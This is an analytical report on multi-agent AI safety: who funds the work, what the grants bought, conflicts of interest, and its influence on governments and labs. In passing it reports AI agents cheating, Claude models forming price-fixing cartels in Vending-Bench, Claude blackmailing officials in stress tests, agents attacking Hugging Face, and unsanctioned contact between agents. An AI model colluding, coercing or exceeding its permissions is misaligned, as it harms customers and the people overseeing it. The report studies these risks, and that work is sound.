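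Peers can also improve an agent's behavior. Honest warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments, and another agent's veto stopped the email to the dataset's owner. Agents need to trust some messages more than others, and Anthropic points out that people rely on institutions for this. Courts, for example, discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain but can still protect a lone witness. Agents have no comparable court and usually have no reputation to lose.

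Developers could also measure how well an agent can coerce others before deciding where to use it. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) has funded Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical ways to measure this ability and to model the risks at different levels of it. The foundation acknowledges that cooperation depends on some of the same abilities as coercion. A high score would therefore be a reason for caution but not necessarily for removing the ability, since an agent without it might be unable to make a useful promise.

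Measuring an agent's ability also doesn't show how the agent will use it. Anthropic found that its more capable models weren't consistently more considerate, and that they could take forceful action faster. Tests of coercion would be more useful if they gave an agent one ability and several ways to use it. For example, researchers could give the drinks-machine agent its $100 deposit and see whether it used the money to guarantee refunds, prop up prices or threaten its rival. They could then repeat the test with a principal who would profit from the cartel.

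## Who paid for the work and what the money bought

The Cooperative AI Foundation granted 639,830 Swedish kronor (roughly $65,000) to Sophia Hatz's study of AI coercion. Like most of the foundation's money, this probably came from Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit. Google, Schmidt Sciences and the British government made larger sums available in 2026, but funders often announce much more than they are known to have awarded.

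| Source | Announced or sought | Known awards or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation | $15 million pledged to it in 2021 | 17 published grants, about $3.7 million, by July 2025 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | $400,000 sought for 2026 | Total spending not given in its appeal |
| Joint funding call of June 2026 | Up to $10 million | No awards apparently announced by early December 2026 |
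| ARIA's Scaling Trust program | Nearly £50 million | Seven tool projects and two theory teams, without published sums |

Adding these figures together could count some money twice. ARIA is also a partner in the joint call, for example, and any money it contributes might come from the Scaling Trust budget.

### The foundation's main donor

The donor was called the Center for Emerging Risk Research when it committed $15 million in May 2021, as the Cooperative AI Foundation announced at the time. It became Polaris Ventures in July 2022, when it had assets of around $200 million, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and later Macroscopic Ventures. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* gives a figure of up to $100 million a year, but that includes investments and other causes such as animal welfare.

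The Cooperative AI Foundation received the pledge in instalments. Its *Trustees' report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2023* (2023) records £1.95 million from the donor, about 99% of that year's income, as part of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million. Its *Trustees' report and financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2024* (2024) records another $3.0 million and puts the commitment at $11.4 million, apparently the same commitment in dollars. Some of the remaining $3.6 million of the original pledge may have paid for grants made in 2021, before the foundation was a registered charity.

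The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* shows how much the foundation received and spent. The 2022 figures cover only six months.

| Period | Income | Spending | Grants to institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2.42 million | £0.09 million | Under £0.02 million |
| 2023 | £1.97 million | £2.35 million | £1.80 million |
| 2024 | £2.37 million | £1.73 million | £0.75 million |

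In its accounts, the foundation counts most grants as spending when it offers them, so a university may receive the money later. Even on that basis, the foundation spent less than it received. At the end of 2024 it had reserves of £2.72 million, although its policy required only about £150,000.

The Cooperative AI Foundation had planned to commit up to £1.57 million to new research in 2024 if it received enough good proposals. More than 350 people or groups applied, but it funded only three proposals, for a total of £657,000, and asked two other applicants for revisions. A shortage of suitable proposals seems to have limited its grants that year more than a shortage of money, though it may have been saving some of its reserves for later years. The foundation responded by making its guidance more specific, asking only the best applicants for full proposals, and adding a track for early-career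 researchers.

### What the grants bought

The table shows some of the 17 grants the Cooperative AI Foundation had published by July 2025. Another four grants it made in 2025 were not yet public.

| Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon (Conitzer) | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Set up a lab on the game theory of AI agents |
| Oxford (Foerster) | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Hire a new lab's first postdoctoral researcher |
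| Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Test how language models cooperate and negotiate |
| Stanford | $500,000 | 2024–25 | Model how people judge whether agents help or hinder one another |
| Michigan | $347,424 | 2024–26 | Measure cooperation among competing algorithms |
| Harvard (Doshi-Velez) | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Help people negotiate in humanitarian crises |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 2025–26 | Study how training might produce goals such as spite |
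| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | 2025 | Assess risks to international security from interacting agents |

The clearest results are new research groups. The Oxford grant paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt's postdoctoral position, and he now leads his own group on multi-agent security. The Carnegie Mellon grant helped establish Conitzer's lab, but the foundation deserves only part of the credit because its donor separately committed $3 million to the lab.

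The grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk shows how much a small project can depend on one person. It went to Mia Taylor, who left the center in August 2025, about a month after the foundation published the award. The center continued the research but had published no results by its 2025 annual review.

The Cooperative AI Foundation also pays for events, which produce quicker but less informative results. Its 2023 contest for cooperative agents, run with Google DeepMind and MIT, attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams. A 2024 contest for language-model agents attracted 878 submissions from 197 participants, 15 of which beat the best agent the organizers supplied for comparison. In a survey after the 2024 summer school, 74% of respondents said it had made them more motivated to work in the field. None of these results is evidence that AI agents became safer. The foundation says most of its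 effects will take years, so for now it mainly reports how well it carried out its plans.

### Less money for each student

The foundation began offering doctoral fellowships in 2024. The living support has since become much less generous.

| Fellowship year | Applications | Fellows | Support for living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 150 | 16 offers | Eight had the full funding package |
| 2026 | 240 | 14 | Up to $40,000 a year for the highest-ranked |
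| 2027 | Open until December 20, 2026 | Not yet chosen | None |

The Cooperative AI Foundation announced that applications rose 35% in 2026, but the increase would be 60% based on the 150 first-round applications listed in its accounts. The foundation judged 30% of the first-round applications, or about 45, to be relevant and of high quality, but had only 16 places.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* sets out the new terms. Fellows will receive $7,000 a year for conferences and computing and $600 for wellbeing and productivity, plus small equipment grants and invitations to events. They must apply each year to extend the fellowship. For a group of 14, the two budgets would cost $106,400 a year. By comparison, one of the highest-ranked fellows in 2026 could receive $120,000 for living expenses over three years.

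The foundation hasn't given a reason for the change. The change might spread the money among more students, and those with other funding can still benefit. But if the field lacks people who can write good proposals, withdrawing living support seems likely to make that shortage worse, because students without a salary can't live on money meant for conferences.

The four-year commitment may also be running out. If all the donations from 2022 to 2024 came from it, about £2.2 million of the £8.95 million remained to be paid. The Cooperative AI Foundation made finding new money and "building a diversified funding base" part of the job in its 2026 advertisement for a chief executive.

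In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, the Center on Long-Term Risk asked donors for $400,000 to expand in 2026 and keep a year's spending in reserve. The money would help pay for the planned new staff and computing. The center's research on spite had grants from the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit. Macroscopic Ventures has also funded the center directly, so a grant from the foundation diversifies the center's income less than it appears to, because much of the foundation's money comes from Macroscopic too.

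### The $10 million call

In June 2026 the foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, in offering researchers a total of up to $10 million. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, manages the call for proposals. Applicants could ask for up to $300,000 for exploratory work or between $300,000 and $1 million for larger projects. The full $10 million would pay for ten of the largest projects or 33 of the largest exploratory ones.

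The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners divide the research into four areas:

- *Sandboxes and testbeds* are simulated settings where many advanced agents can interact over long periods with realistic tools, memory and money.
- *The science of agent networks* is about how the behaviour of a group depends on its members and their connections.
- *Agent infrastructure* covers the systems agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments.
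- *Oversight and control* includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to particular agents, and stopping harmful behaviour.

The funders put testbeds first because results in the other three areas are hard to compare without them. This is a sensible priority, but all the projects will last one or two years, so a team that needs a new testbed may not have one until its own grant is nearly over. The funders encourage teams to collaborate across areas, which would help if the teams building testbeds shared early versions.

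The Cooperative AI Foundation's list of exclusions reveals more about the kind of field the foundation wants. The categories below come from its *Out-of-Scope Topics*. The examples are illustrative, and reviewers might judge some of them differently.

| Excluded | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of individual agents | Defending an agent against malicious web pages |
| Making agents more cooperative without testing more than two together | Training one model to be less spiteful |
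| Solutions that need one party to control every agent | A lead agent that manages a company's other agents |
| Helping people cooperate with one another | The Harvard project on humanitarian negotiation |
| Purely conceptual or policy work | Much of the theory of safe Pareto improvements |
| Toy systems | A repeated prisoner's dilemma with no credible link to realistic agents |

The funders also rule out research that mainly makes agents more capable, work on unequal access to agents, commercial products, and ordinary identity or reputation schemes that ignore how AI is different. One such difference is that an agent with a bad reputation can be copied and start again under another name.

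Excluding toy systems addresses the main weakness of many earlier experiments, which used simple games. But it makes taking part more expensive, since realistic simulations with leading models need more computing power and engineering than a payoff matrix. The call may favour well-equipped teams, although junior academics and independent researchers were eligible. Companies could take part only as partners of a nonprofit or university.

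When reviewing proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation considers whether businesses would leave the problem unsolved, a test it calls "philanthropic fit". Reviewers weigh this alongside seven other considerations, so a strong proposal might succeed even if a company would eventually have done the work.

Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to notify applicants in autumn. As of early December, the call had produced a research agenda and a promise of funding. The funders do not appear to have announced any awards, though they may have told applicants privately.

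### Contracts without intermediaries

ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, has the largest budget of the funders considered here, at least on paper. Its Scaling Trust program has nearly £50 million, more than four times the foundation's founding pledge. The program aims to let agents make secure contracts automatically and on a large scale, without intermediaries. Two companies' agents could then trade without a shared marketplace, which might keep a few large platforms from controlling the agent economy.

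Disputes are harder to settle without intermediaries. In the mistaken hardware purchase described earlier, the buyer needed a marketplace to settle the dispute. A self-enforcing contract would have paid the seller whether or not the agent had authority to buy. ARIA's approach will therefore work best where software can check everything that matters about a deal, or where the parties also agree on a way to reverse mistakes.

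ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects that build tools:

- Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure.
- Tariq Elahi of Edinburgh is developing a system that reasons about the security of new multi-agent protocols.
- Samuele Marro's Institute for Decentralized AI is automating the design of rules for interaction.
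- The RDI Foundation is developing and testing agents that can audit cryptographic protocols.
- Amanda Prorok of Cambridge is embedding watermarks in robots' movements.
- Matta, a manufacturing company, is providing factory data for others to use.
- Davide Crapis of Multiscalar Intelligence leads Project HAMMER.

Two further teams are doing theoretical work on whether confidentiality can be built into an AI system and how a model might learn to supply a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA also runs a competition called the Arena, in which tools and agents will face attacks. The tools are open source by default. ARIA awards new grants every quarter, and its project list doesn't include individual sums, so it is unclear how much of the £50 million ARIA has committed.

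Much of this work is closer to building useful infrastructure than to studying danger. Secure contracts could prevent fraud between agents, but they could also help two sellers' agents enforce a price-fixing deal. Counting the whole budget as spending on multi-agent safety would therefore overstate the subject's funding.

### Whether the work is neglected

Comparison with other grants suggests that multi-agent safety is still a minor interest for funders. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit that researches AI alignment. *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is the base grant and the other $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and computing needs. The base grant alone is more than ten times the maximum value of the joint call, and it goes to one organization. The grant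 took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

Google.org also awarded $36 million in October 2026 to 17 organizations that use AI for science (Johnson, 2026, *17 organizations using AI to accelerate scientific breakthroughs*). The average grant was about $2.1 million, twice the largest grant available from the multi-agent call.

These comparisons are rough, because Resolution will spend heavily on computing and salaries, and a large grant to one alignment group doesn't show how much multi-agent research deserves. But the comparisons do support the claim that multi-agent research receives little money compared with alignment. Multi-agent risks are also a small part of what Schmidt Sciences funds in AI safety. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, its research agenda for 2026, covers them in one of the two parts of the final section, and most of the rest is about understanding, testing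 and supervising AI systems in general.

A neglected subject isn't necessarily short of money at every stage. In 2024 the foundation had unspent money and still rejected almost all its applicants. If the joint call attracts more strong proposals than it can fund, more funding would be the obvious next step. If the funders struggle to spend the $10 million, training researchers and building shared testbeds should come first. The funders could help others judge this by publishing how many applications they received, how many they considered good enough to fund, and how much they awarded.

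### Whether companies would have paid

Companies and government funded this work alongside philanthropies. Google DeepMind is a company laboratory, Google.org is a company's charitable arm, and ARIA spends public money. The AI Safety Fund pays for independent research and testing of advanced models. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes it as an initiative of more than $10 million, backed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as by several philanthropies, including Schmidt Sciences.

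Companies will probably pay for some research that benefits outsiders, but less than it is worth to society, because each company gets only part of the benefit. Sharing the cost helps, but it also makes it hard to tell how much a company is contributing. The partners in the June call have not said how much of the $10 million each will pay. If Google pays most of it, the call is mainly corporate research funding with outside advice, but if Schmidt Sciences and the foundation pay most of it, philanthropy is subsidizing the study of risks that Google's products help to create.

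Card networks have systems for identifying agents, so some of the work may also have a commercial market. Philanthropic money probably makes the most difference on questions such as whether competing firms' agents are quietly keeping prices high, because the customers who would benefit from the answer have no practical way to pay for it together.

### Funders, trustees and grantees

Google sells AI agents and created the Agent2Agent protocol, and its lab is helping to fund research into weaknesses in such systems. This could be valuable because a developer can supply technical knowledge that outsiders lack. The funding also gives Google some influence over which weaknesses researchers look for.

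In the call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners ask for work that strengthens existing protocols, arguing that replacing widely used systems would be less practical. That is reasonable, but it also suits Google, which created one of those systems. The ban on lobbying and on research that advocates particular laws is common for charitable money, but it also means that nobody can use these grants to campaign for regulation of Google's agents.

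The three papers that inspired the call came from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation, so three of the funders are paying researchers to develop the funders' ideas. Proposals don't have to match the listed topics exactly, but the call excludes single-agent research, so it is unlikely to pay for a direct test of whether the same money would do more good there.

Some of the published terms protect researchers' independence. Schmidt Sciences runs the process, and awardees normally keep the intellectual property they create. But a project's funder may add its own conditions, and Schmidt Sciences usually pays one year at a time, depending partly on progress. The Cooperative AI Foundation's published criteria and answers don't include a rule on reviewers' conflicts of interest or a promise that funders can't delay unwelcome results. Both would be easy to add to the final agreements.

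The AI Safety Fund shows how such safeguards can weaken. An outside organization, Meridian, originally administered it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over the fund's management. The Forum is an industry body whose founding members include the four companies.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's ties are closer, partly because the field is so small. Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION* lists among the current trustees Allan Dafoe, a co-author of Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, and Jesse Clifton, who led the Center on Long-Term Risk until January 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a trustee until March 2025. The foundation's main donor, Macroscopic Ventures, was an early investor in Anthropic and therefore stands to gain financially from the success of a company whose agents the field studies.

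Grants and fellowships also often go to people who already have links to the foundation. Three of the 14 fellows for 2026 have supervisors who have received its grants. Jakob Foerster supervises two, and Ariel Procaccia and Finale Doshi-Velez jointly advise the third. Akash Agrawal, also a fellow, wrote his paper on shutdown with Lewis Hammond, the foundation's research director. In a small field, a funder that avoided everyone it knew would have few qualified people left to support, so the links themselves are less of a concern than the risk that the same group chooses the questions, reviews the proposals and judges the results.

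The Cooperative AI Foundation has some protection against this. Outside experts review grant applications, and a committee that includes external advisers makes recommendations. In 2023 the trustees made the final decision only on grants above £200,000, but the foundation had lowered that limit to £50,000 by its next annual report. The trustees now decide on more grants, though some of them have ties to possible recipients themselves.

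The £74,344 grant to the Center on Long-Term Risk is above the new limit. Clifton became a trustee on June 6, 2025, and the Cooperative AI Foundation published the grant in July. The published entry doesn't include the date of the decision, which may have come before Clifton joined, and there is no evidence that he influenced it. The foundation declared no transactions with related parties in its 2023 accounts, but in accounting, "related parties" generally doesn't include former colleagues or co-authors. Outsiders could check cases like this one if the foundation published the date of each decision and the names of any trustees who stepped aside.

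## What the programs influenced in governments and labs

Citations and commissions are the best public evidence that anyone has used the programs' work, though neither proves that a government or company would have acted differently without it. Similar wording is weaker evidence, and the fact that a policy followed a program's report is weaker still. By this standard, the programs have clearly influenced how international expert reports describe interacting agents. Their influence on official standards and what companies test is much harder to establish.

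### The international reports

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, summarises research on advanced AI for policymakers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and 29 governments back it. Its section on reliability cites the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 risk report five times and draws on other work from the field.

| Work cited | Where it came from | What it supports |
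|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Cooperative AI Foundation | Miscoordination, conflict and collusion are distinct failures |
| GovSim | Zhijing Jin's group | Agents can mismanage a shared resource |
| A 2025 paper on risk analysis | Gradient Institute | Agents built on the same model may fail together |
| *Infrastructure for AI Agents* | GovAI | Researchers are developing standards for how agents communicate |
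| *Visibility into AI Agents* | GovAI | Monitoring agents' interactions would improve oversight |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the foundation's terms but not its main argument. It treats conflict between agents as a reliability problem, and defines reliability as how far a system works as its developer or user intends. The loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma are perfectly reliable by that definition. A policymaker who read only that section of the report might conclude that making agents more reliable would solve the problem, but the foundation denies this.

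The report states that there is still little empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems. However, it includes GovSim in a table of documented reliability problems, next to cases such as legal briefs that cited non-existent precedents. GovSim was a simulation, so it doesn't belong in the same category.

The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, a month before the foundation's risk report. It warned that a flaw in one widely used model could cause failures in several industries at once, but attributed this risk to market concentration. The 2026 edition makes a similar point about agents built on the same model, and cites the Gradient Institute for it. By then, the concern had become part of a discussion of how agents interact.

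Some of the people behind the cited work also helped with the report. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources names the Gradient Institute among the Australian contributors on its page *International AI safety report 2026* (updated June 2026). This overlap is normal for an expert report, but it makes a citation weaker evidence that the work persuaded outsiders.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities, changed more between editions. In 2025 its section on testing included a paragraph on interacting agents, with the example of a self-driving car that might be safe among human drivers but unsafe among other self-driving cars, which may behave differently. The paragraph cited Hammond, Dafoe and Chan, who have all worked on programs described here.

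*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a section on infrastructure and institutions for agents. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including "multi-agent stability". It recommends that developers work out how errors might build up or spread between agents, and that deployers test groups of agents even if each agent has passed its own tests.

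GovAI's influence is clearest in the passage on infrastructure, which follows the three functions that Chan and colleagues used to group their tools. The passage on institutions cites nine works, including two by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, one by Tewolde and colleagues, and two by Gillian Hadfield, who chairs the foundation's trustees. The Singapore writers thus used these programs for specific proposals as well as general warnings.

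Chan is also listed as a contributor, so he may have helped get his own framework adopted. The contributor list includes nobody from the Cooperative AI Foundation or the Center on Long-Term Risk. Citations of the foundation's work are therefore somewhat better evidence of outside interest than citations of GovAI's.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's influence is much less visible. Neither document mentions safe Pareto improvements in its main passages on interacting agents. The center contributed indirectly through Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the foundation's risk report. It addresses most of its requests to AI companies, so international reports are not the best measure of its influence.

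*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, has a separate category for multi-agent risks, which it defines in terms of conflict, collusion, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. The definition reads like a condensed version of the foundation's taxonomy. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, but it doesn't prove that the category came from the taxonomy.

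### Standards and official guidance

The Singapore companion report also lists what official bodies have written about interacting agents.

| Body | Document | Point about interacting agents |
|---|---|---|
| US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Request for information on agent security | Treats multi-agent threats as a separate area of risk |
| Several national cybersecurity agencies | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Names cascading failures as a key challenge to wider use |
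| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | Governance framework for agents | Warns that coordination can have unpredictable results |
| China's TC260 standards committee | Research report on agent safety | Lists spreading hallucinations, deadlock and overloaded resources |

These documents show that the subject has reached officials in several countries, but the companion report doesn't trace where each body got its ideas, so it's unclear whether the programs were the source. Cybersecurity agencies have long worried about failures that spread through connected systems, and could easily have extended that concern to agents without reading the foundation's work.

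NIST's January 2026 request for information asked companies and researchers for advice and doesn't bind anyone. OpenAI replied that an incident might result from the order and combination of an agent's actions, even if no single component had failed. Perplexity called for more research on how agents interact in realistic, changing settings. With these replies, companies are helping to define the problem that NIST may later set standards for.

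European law has less that is specific to groups of agents. Article 60 of the AI Act, the EU provision on testing that the companion report cites, requires a formal process with registration and participants' consent when developers test high-risk systems. It covers AI systems in general, so a developer could presumably comply without testing any agents together.

The links to the programs are closer on agent identity, but still incomplete. The Singapore Consensus finds that agreement is strongest on credentials that identify agents, citing a proposal for authenticated delegation that Chan and Samuele Marro co-wrote, along with work by the OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body. It then mentions NIST's initiative on agent standards. Researchers at nonprofits and in industry were both working on this problem, so NIST could have learned about it from either group.

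### What governments commissioned

Australia's government has used the Gradient Institute's work on interacting agents at least twice. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources presented the institute's first report as part of the government's effort to strengthen the science of AI safety. Tiberio Caetano, the institute's chief scientist, summarized its main point: "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents." In the report, the institute advised organizations to test groups of agents in stages, from controlled simulations to monitored pilots.

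The second report, by Reid and colleagues, sorts agents by who governs them. The Australian AI Safety Institute released it on August 10, 2026, according to Solomon's *When AI agents interact* (2026). To explain its relevance, Solomon noted that Australian organizations already use agents to book appointments, check stock and draft emails. The next step is for those agents to deal with the agents of suppliers and customers.

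These reports are good evidence that the Australian government wanted research on the subject. The first, a Gradient Institute paper, also had some effect abroad, since the 2026 international report cites it. But the institute is not one of the programs that started the field, and a shared premise doesn't show that those programs persuaded Australia to pay for the work.

The programs' influence in Britain is harder to judge. In 2023 Hammond planned to propose multi-agent tests to what is now the UK AI Security Institute. Three years later, the institute made its best-known finding about interacting agents by accident, through the unsanctioned contact during its cybersecurity test. That incident gave the institute a strong reason to study interaction, but it isn't evidence that the institute had adopted Hammond's proposal.

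The foundation directly funded one attempt to reach diplomats and defence officials. In a 2025 essay, three researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) described how interacting agents could threaten international security. In one scenario, two states each deploy cybersecurity agents. One state's agents learn that bolder attacks get them further into the other's network, while the other state's agents learn that retaliating works better than passive defence. Each side then has a reason to escalate, although neither government may have wanted a confrontation.

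In another scenario, agents running a laboratory fail to coordinate on safety rules and release a pathogen. Both scenarios are plausible enough to justify research, but they are hypothetical. Some of the essay's evidence also fits poorly. The SIPRI researchers cite stress tests in which Claude tried to blackmail company officials as an example of unexpected behaviour from agents. Those tests involved an agent threatening people, so they reveal little about how agents interact with each other.

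Most safety evaluations take place inside individual companies, and SIPRI's researchers found no framework that required or enabled companies to test their agents against one another's. Their essay suggested neutral test environments, which the International Telecommunication Union, the network of national AI safety institutes or the Frontier Model Forum could help coordinate. Hammond and colleagues had already suggested safety institutes and the Forum as go-betweens.

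The foundation's grant brought one of its ideas to a new audience. That was a sensible use of a small grant, but because the foundation paid for the essay, it is weak evidence of independent agreement. The SIPRI researchers also went further than the foundation usually does by asking whether governments should use agents in sensitive fields at all.

### What AI companies test and build

Company safety documents contain little testing of several agents together. Beyond basic capability tests, Anderson found only one such evaluation, Vending-Bench Arena, in system cards by August 26, 2026. It comes from a commercial testing company, so its use isn't evidence of the nonprofits' influence. Anderson's count doesn't cover models released that autumn, and later cards may include more such evaluations.

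In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledges a related danger, that a model without lasting bad goals may still misbehave in certain situations. Anderson found the company's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but thought the company underestimated the chance that many copies would go wrong at once. This disagreement over likelihood suggests that at least some of the nonprofits' concerns were already familiar inside the company.

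Companies have done more to control groups of agents in their products. According to the Singapore companion report, Anthropic's system for managing agents limits how many can run at once and how far they can delegate work down a chain. It also keeps each subordinate agent's information separate. The Chinese company Tencent gives each agent its own operating-system kernel, so that a failure in one doesn't bring down others on the same machine. Such limits would slow the spread of errors, as the foundation recommends, but they would also save customers money and make systems easier to run.

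Nothing in the companion report links company tests at Amazon or Microsoft to the nonprofits. Amazon's cloud division measures how efficiently agents communicate, coordinate and hand over tasks, which any customer would want to know. Microsoft's tests address safety more directly, and they found risks that appeared only at the level of the network, including self-spreading attacks and attacks that pass through a chain of agents without any agent detecting them.

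The clearest evidence of influence on a lab is at Google DeepMind, whose joint $10 million funding call drew partly on the foundation's risk report. But the foundation helped fund that call, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the agenda that inspired the foundation, so it was not an outsider persuading the company to take an interest.

The protections that have worked in real incidents so far are familiar ones. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites detection by security teams and a human maintainer who refused malicious code. Neither Hugging Face's monitoring nor the maintainer's judgment depended on agent IDs, market rules or any other measure the programs had proposed. Hardly anyone had deployed those measures, so they may still be useful, but the programs can't yet point to a serious incident that their proposals helped to stop.

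### People who moved

The Cooperative AI Foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker as its first chief executive in September 2026, with a start date in October (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). Goebelbecker had spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute, where she worked with its leaders on strategy while it grew from dozens of staff to hundreds. Earlier, she helped launch a public-private cybersecurity program worth more than $100 million for New York City.

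Her appointment gives the foundation someone who knows how a government safety institute sets its priorities, which could help the foundation get its proposals adopted. For now, though, the appointment shows the foundation learning from government more than influencing it. Hadfield said it was time for the foundation to expand its work.

Earlier moves, such as Caspar Oesterheld's from the Center on Long-Term Risk to Carnegie Mellon and Allan Dafoe's from GovAI to Google DeepMind, did more to connect the programs with one another. People who make such moves can spread ideas without citing them, so citation counts will miss some of the programs' influence.

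### Why Singapore's experts turned to agents

Three other developments could explain the attention that agents received in the 2026 Singapore Consensus: companies were deploying them, some had caused serious incidents, and AI companies were publishing their own findings.

The summer's incidents can't be the reason for this focus, because the experts met on May 18 and 19, two months before OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They knew about the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, but the main report discusses it as a misuse of AI for cyberattacks, not as a problem of interaction.

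Deployment is a much better explanation, and it is the one the organizers give. They say that agent releases accelerated sharply in 2025, and that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. They also mention Moltbook as a place where agents interact in ways that people poorly understand. Companies' research had some influence too, since the companion report cites work by Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

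Commercial deployment probably made agents a major topic, but it doesn't explain what the experts recommended. The programs shaped much of what the experts wrote about agents. The 2025 edition had already cited Hammond, Dafoe and Chan, before most of that year's growth in deployment. When the experts needed categories and proposals a year later, the programs had already produced them.

That influence probably varied by topic. Without GovAI, the experts would very likely still have discussed agent identity, because the OpenID Foundation and NIST were working on it. But they would have had far less to cite on reputation systems, mediators and market rules for agents, where most of the ideas came from Google DeepMind, Tewolde and Hadfield.

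### Why Anthropic began testing groups of agents

The evidence that the programs influenced Anthropic's August 2026 experiments is weaker. *Guardrails Between Agents* finds examples of all three of the foundation's failure modes in Anthropic's results. This comparison is the paper's own, so it shows that the taxonomy fits the experiments, but not that Anthropic used the taxonomy to design them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former trustee of the foundation, could have brought its ideas to the company, but his ties to both don't show that he did.

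Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to study groups of agents, and would probably have done so even without the foundation. Its customers use many agents at once, often on shared code. *Worse Together* cites a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write more than 20% of public changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. Claude models had also formed price-fixing cartels in Vending-Bench before the experiments came out.

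OpenAI's announcement in July may have made publication more urgent, but it probably did not prompt Anthropic's research. Anthropic published only weeks later, and its experiments probably took longer than that to plan and analyse. They ranged from pricing and software development to group decisions, and covered several generations of models.

Researchers outside the labs now cite both real incidents and the programs' arguments. *Worse Together* cites the Hugging Face attack and agents' hijacking of a public wiki as evidence of serious harm, and it cites Hammond and colleagues for the claim that conflict and miscoordination could become catastrophic. The incidents make the problem harder to dismiss, but they don't yet support the claim about catastrophe, for which researchers still depend on the programs' arguments.
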